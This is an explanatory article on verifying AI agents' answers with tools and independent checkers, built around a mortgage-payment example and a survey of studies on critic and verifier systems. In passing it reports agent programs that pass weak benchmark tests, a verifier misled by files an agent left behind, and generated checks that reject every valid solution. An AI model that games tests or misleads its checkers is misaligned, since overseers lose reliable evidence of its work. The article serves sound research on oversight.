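Comparing the answer with the tool's output shows whether the answer reports it accurately. Rerunning the call shows whether the tool gives the same result twice, which can expose a temporary fault. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* (Dunn, Schultz and Musser, 2026) treats whether a result can be repeated as a separate question from whether it is correct.

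A range check rules out impossible values. The first month's interest is 0.5% of $240,000, or $1,200, and a payment that doesn't exceed it never reduces the debt. This lower limit catches the interest-only calculator but not the wrong term, which an upper limit can catch. If the borrower repaid the principal in 360 equal parts of $666.67 and paid interest on the remaining balance, the first payment would be $1,866.67 and every later one would be smaller. A constant payment that clears the same loan over the same term must therefore be below $1,866.67, so $2,025.26 is too high. But if the software calculated the limit from the logged term of 15 years, it would get $2,533.33 and accept the answer.

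A unit check compares what the numbers measure. If the agent enters 6% as the monthly rate, the check can multiply it by twelve, get 72% a year and compare that with the 6% annual rate in the question.

Checking outputs against known relations tests the tool itself. For example, doubling the loan should double the payment. The calculator that assumes payment at the start of each month passes this test, but it fails on a one-month loan of $240,000. The borrower should repay $241,200 at the end of the month, and the calculator returns $240,000. Neither test can show that the agent requested the right calculation.

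The strongest check in the table is to pay off the loan. A program starts with a debt of $240,000, adds 0.5% interest each month and subtracts the payment:

new balance = old balance × 1.005 − payment.

With a monthly payment of $2,025.26, the balance is $239,174.74 after one month and reaches zero with payment 180. Here are the results for the correct payment and the six wrong ones.

| Monthly payment | Source of the figure | What happens to the debt |
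|---|---|---|
| $1,438.92 | Correct calculation | $1.27 remains after 360 payments |
| $1,431.76 | Payment assumed at the start of each month | About $7,194 remains after 360 payments |
| $1,483.92 | Two digits swapped | Payment 332 clears it |
| $1,516.96 | Outdated interest rate | Payment 314 clears it |
| $2,025.26 | Term of 15 years | Payment 180 clears it |
| $14,400.00 | Yearly rate entered as monthly | Payment 18 clears it |
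| $1,200.00 | Interest-only calculator | $240,000 remains after 360 payments |

Rounding the payment to the nearest cent can shift the final balance by about $5, and an error of a whole cent shifts it by about $10. The check can therefore confirm the payment to the cent. It also doesn't use the payment formula, so it wouldn't repeat a programmer's mistake in that formula.

But the program assumes that the borrower pays at the end of each month, which is usual for loans but not stated in the question. If this lender collects payments at the start of the month, $1,431.76 is correct, but the check would reject it. If the user had asked for a loan "at today's rate", the critic would also need a second, independent source for the rate, because two websites that copy the same old table would agree even if the rate had changed.

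### Who reads the question?

A check has to start from the user's question, not the agent's reading of it. Software can compare 15 with 30 once it has both numbers, but someone or something has to find the 30 in the user's sentence. If the user types the term into a labelled box on a web form, no language model is needed. In an ordinary sentence, simple pattern matching, such as looking for a number before the word "years", would fail for a user who borrowed over 30 years and has 15 left. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, reports a similar mistake in its coded checks, which sometimes confused the number of instalments with the length of the term.

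A language model is therefore still useful for reading the question, preferably before it sees the agent's values. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on the arguments of tool calls. They first showed that critics tend to accept whatever value appears in their input. In one test, an earlier tool output listed the correct value among seven wrong ones. When the software cut off the text before the correct value, the AUROC of all four critics fell from at least 0.92 to 0.49 or less.

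Ma and colleagues then had a separate model read the full history, without the agent's proposed value, and write down the expected value and its source. Given this note, the critics reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. When the separate model could see the proposed value, it was up to six times as likely to name a wrong value as the expected one.

The note has to be right, though. When the researchers replaced its correct value with a wrong one, the critics accepted that wrong value 20 to 58 percentage points more often on the two benchmarks with errors made by real models. The critics had at most 27 billion parameters, and a wrong note may mislead stronger ones less often.

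For the loan, the reading model would write "$240,000, 6% a year, 30 years", and ordinary software could do the rest. The language model would then have one small task, which a person could check at a glance.

### Early evidence for outside checks

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave language models a search engine for factual questions and a program interpreter for mathematics. The model wrote an answer, used the tool to look for errors and revised it. The researchers also ran the critic without the tool. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the ChatGPT model of the time.

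| Questions | First answer | Critic without tool | Critic with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous factual questions) | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| TabMWP (mathematics with tables) | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

The search engine accounted for most of the gain on questions of fact. In mathematics, most of the gain remained without the tool, possibly because the first answers were already programs, which left less arithmetic to correct. With an older model, the critic lowered accuracy on a third set of mathematics problems from 84.0% to 80.7%, with or without the tool.

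Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, took the stricter view that language models should propose solutions and outside programs should decide which ones to accept. They call this design LLM-Modulo, and they call a checking program sound if it never accepts a wrong solution. A language model may also help write the checking program's rules, but people should review them. The design builds on the group's finding, described in the previous section, that GPT-4 improved much more with a correct checking program than with its own critiques.

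*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on travel and scheduling problems, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.4% to 40% on planning trips through several cities and from 56.1% to 83.3% on finding meeting times. On detailed travel plans it rose only from 8.3% to 23.9%, because a checker can reject bad plans but can't make the model produce good ones.

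Gundawar and colleagues describe every accepted plan as guaranteed correct, but that is true only if the checks cover the whole task. For travel plans, they used the benchmark's own scoring code as the checker. Another task was to meet as many friends as possible in the time available. As they describe it, the checker for that task tested only whether each meeting was feasible, so it could accept a plan to meet one friend when there was time to meet five.

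### Solving the question again

*VerifiAgent*, a system by Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), first checks whether a solution is complete and consistent. It then chooses a tool, such as a Python interpreter, a logic solver or a search engine, solves the question with it and compares the results. In the main tests, GPT-4o was both the solver and the critic.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, 86% of the solutions that VerifiAgent accepted were correct, compared with 73% for a critic that only read the solution. On HotpotQA, the figures were 56% and 53%. Recalculating a result apparently helps a critic more than searching for a fact when the search may return the wrong page.

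Han and colleagues also let the solver retry until VerifiAgent accepted an answer. With the stronger o1-mini as the critic, GPT-4o's accuracy on MATH rose from 69.4% to 78.0%, with 1.8 attempts per question on average. A majority vote over ten attempts gave 73.5%. But when GPT-4o checked the stronger o3-mini, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 88.3%. A tool doesn't help much if the critic sets up the calculation worse than the solver did.

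### Checking the checker against people

*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies here that had people review the checks. It tests a system that names the biological process a group of genes has in common. GPT-4 proposes a name and an explanation, which the system splits into separate claims. The system then looks up the genes in 18 biological databases and marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted. For the tests, the researchers blocked any database that contained the expected name so that the system couldn't copy the answer.

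People then reviewed the system's decisions on 132 claims and found 122 (92%) correct. The 95% confidence interval would be about 87% to 96% if the claims were independent, but they came from only ten groups of genes, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 92% figure also counts wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims together as errors, so it doesn't give the false acceptance rate.

Wang and colleagues found that the system rejected some correct names because its databases didn't cover them, and accepted some wrong names after consulting an unsuitable database. The checks had a modest effect on the final names. In the largest test set, the average embedding similarity to the correct names was 0.705 with the checks and 0.689 for GPT-4 without them.

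### Verifiers that use tools in 2026

Recent systems give the critic more freedom to investigate. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check mathematics in two passes, both of which can run Python code. The first works from the premises to the answer, and the second works back from the answer to test whether it meets the conditions of the problem. For the loan, the first pass would calculate the payment and the second would test whether that payment clears the debt.

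The verifier chose a correct solution from 128 candidates for 79.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 72.4% for the untrained model. The system did much better than the untrained model even without Python, so the tool explains only part of the gain. A check took 323 seconds on average instead of 119.

The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question. One language model writes the acceptance criteria from the task and a description of the starting files, without seeing the agent's answer or record. Other models propose checks, run them and review the evidence. Fixed software then combines the results, so no language model can award a pass.

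The test used stored attempts from Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of computer tasks that Kwok and colleagues used for their scoring method. In 36 tasks, only some of the five attempts had succeeded. The new system chose correctly in 30 of these, compared with 24 for Kwok and colleagues' method with the same language model. The strongest published version of that method, which uses a different model, would score about 28. Sun and colleagues also gave their system full credit when a successful attempt tied for first with a failed one, so its actual advantage may be smaller.

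The same system also helped an agent while it worked. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the verifier and 63 without it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, it solved 11 of 12 public problems with the verifier and 8 without it. But runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and the researchers didn't give the unaided agent the same amount of computing.

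In one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵. An ordinary numerical comparison would have treated the two as equal, but the verifier found the error by algebra. In another case, the agent wrote a program to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector. The program passed all the benchmark's tests, which checked correctness on only one random matrix of each size. The verifier searched 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program gave a wrong result. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on tools for economic theory, warns of the same weakness in numerical checks that use a single set of random numbers.

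The verifier failed on six tasks in the main test. In two, it accepted a failed attempt because it took its evidence from files the agent had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the necessary checks.

### Correct results that a strict check rejects

Fixed rules usually err by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two checkers on 500 mathematics answers. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while the language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. In one example, the correct answer was 448/15625, and the rule-based checker rejected 0.028672, which is the same number.

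Rule-based checkers can reject many correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 answers that one such checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that an answer accepted by such rules was almost certainly right, but that on one difficult set the rules accepted only 78% of the correct answers. Loosening a rule can let wrong answers through. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts any answer within 1 of the reference if the reference is 10,000 or more, which is too loose for a count of votes or patients.

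Language models can also write the checks, but they tend to add conditions that aren't in the task. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write a checking program for each of 222 agent tasks. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that accepted 67.4% of valid solutions on average and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. A pass from these programs would multiply the odds that a solution is valid by at least 12, raising confidence from 80% to about 98%. A rejection is much weaker evidence, because the programs also rejected about a third of the valid solutions.

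In the records Yin and colleagues examined, at least 88% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. One program for a banking task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query. The model that wrote the program had tested it with an example of a correct solution, but the example didn't use the missing tool and never passed anyway.

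Developers can catch this by running each check on several correct results that differ in permitted ways. For the loan, the check should accept "$1,438.92", "1438.92 dollars" and, if the user asked for a rough figure, "about $1,440". Storing a working check as code also keeps it consistent. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of agents that operate computer programs, coded checks agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language-model judge agreed on 95.

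### When the specification is wrong

A check can follow its specification exactly and still give the wrong result. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) tested checks that a language model wrote for chip designs. Of the 167 that reached formal verification, 86 raised false alarms. Many of these correctly tested a requirement in the documentation that the reference design didn't follow. Running the checks on the reference design revealed these conflicts, but someone still had to decide whether the document or the design was right.

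Established checkers contain errors too. Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the benchmarks' materials. In 35 of those tasks, the software counted skipped tests as passed.

Dunn and colleagues point out that even a proof checker such as Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the original question. A valid proof that $2,025.26 is the payment on a 15-year loan would still not answer the user's question.

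### When to withhold the answer

Software can't calculate the answers to some questions. For example, next year's mortgage rate isn't known yet, and whether to take the shorter loan depends on what the user values. In other cases, an answer exists but the critic lacks the data or can't run the program it needs. A critic that can only accept or reject has to guess in all these cases.

Sun and colleagues' system gives results it couldn't check a separate verdict, "unverified". To pass, a result needs at least one check that examines the files or program the agent produced. A record that a tool returned some value is not enough. By the same rule, a log of the calculator returning $2,025.26 would not be enough to pass the answer, which would remain unverified until a check had tested the payment itself.

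Whether to release an uncertain answer depends on how harmful an error would be. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and no answer scores 0. An answer that is right with probability p then scores p − 4 × (1 − p), or 5p − 4, on average, so releasing it is better than withholding it only if p exceeds 80%.

A person may do better than either option. If a reviewer gives the right answer 98% of the time and the review deducts 0.2 points, the result is worth 0.98 − 0.08 − 0.2 = 0.70. The agent should then send the case to the reviewer whenever p is below 94%. If a wrong answer lost 99 points, even the reviewer's answer would be worse than no answer, and the agent should withhold the figure until someone can establish it with more certainty.

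When a question is ambiguous, asking the user is usually quicker than a review. A borrower can say in a few seconds whether 15 years is the original term or the time remaining, and no specialist can answer that better. A forced verdict makes sense when the agent has to submit something and a wrong answer is no worse than a blank one, as in many benchmarks.

Ma and colleagues recommend sending high-stakes tool calls to a person or to a check that doesn't rely on the judge. They also advise keeping each derived value with the judge's scores, so a reviewer can see why the judge accepted an argument. For the loan, the reviewer should receive the user's original sentence, the values the model read from it and the arguments in the log.
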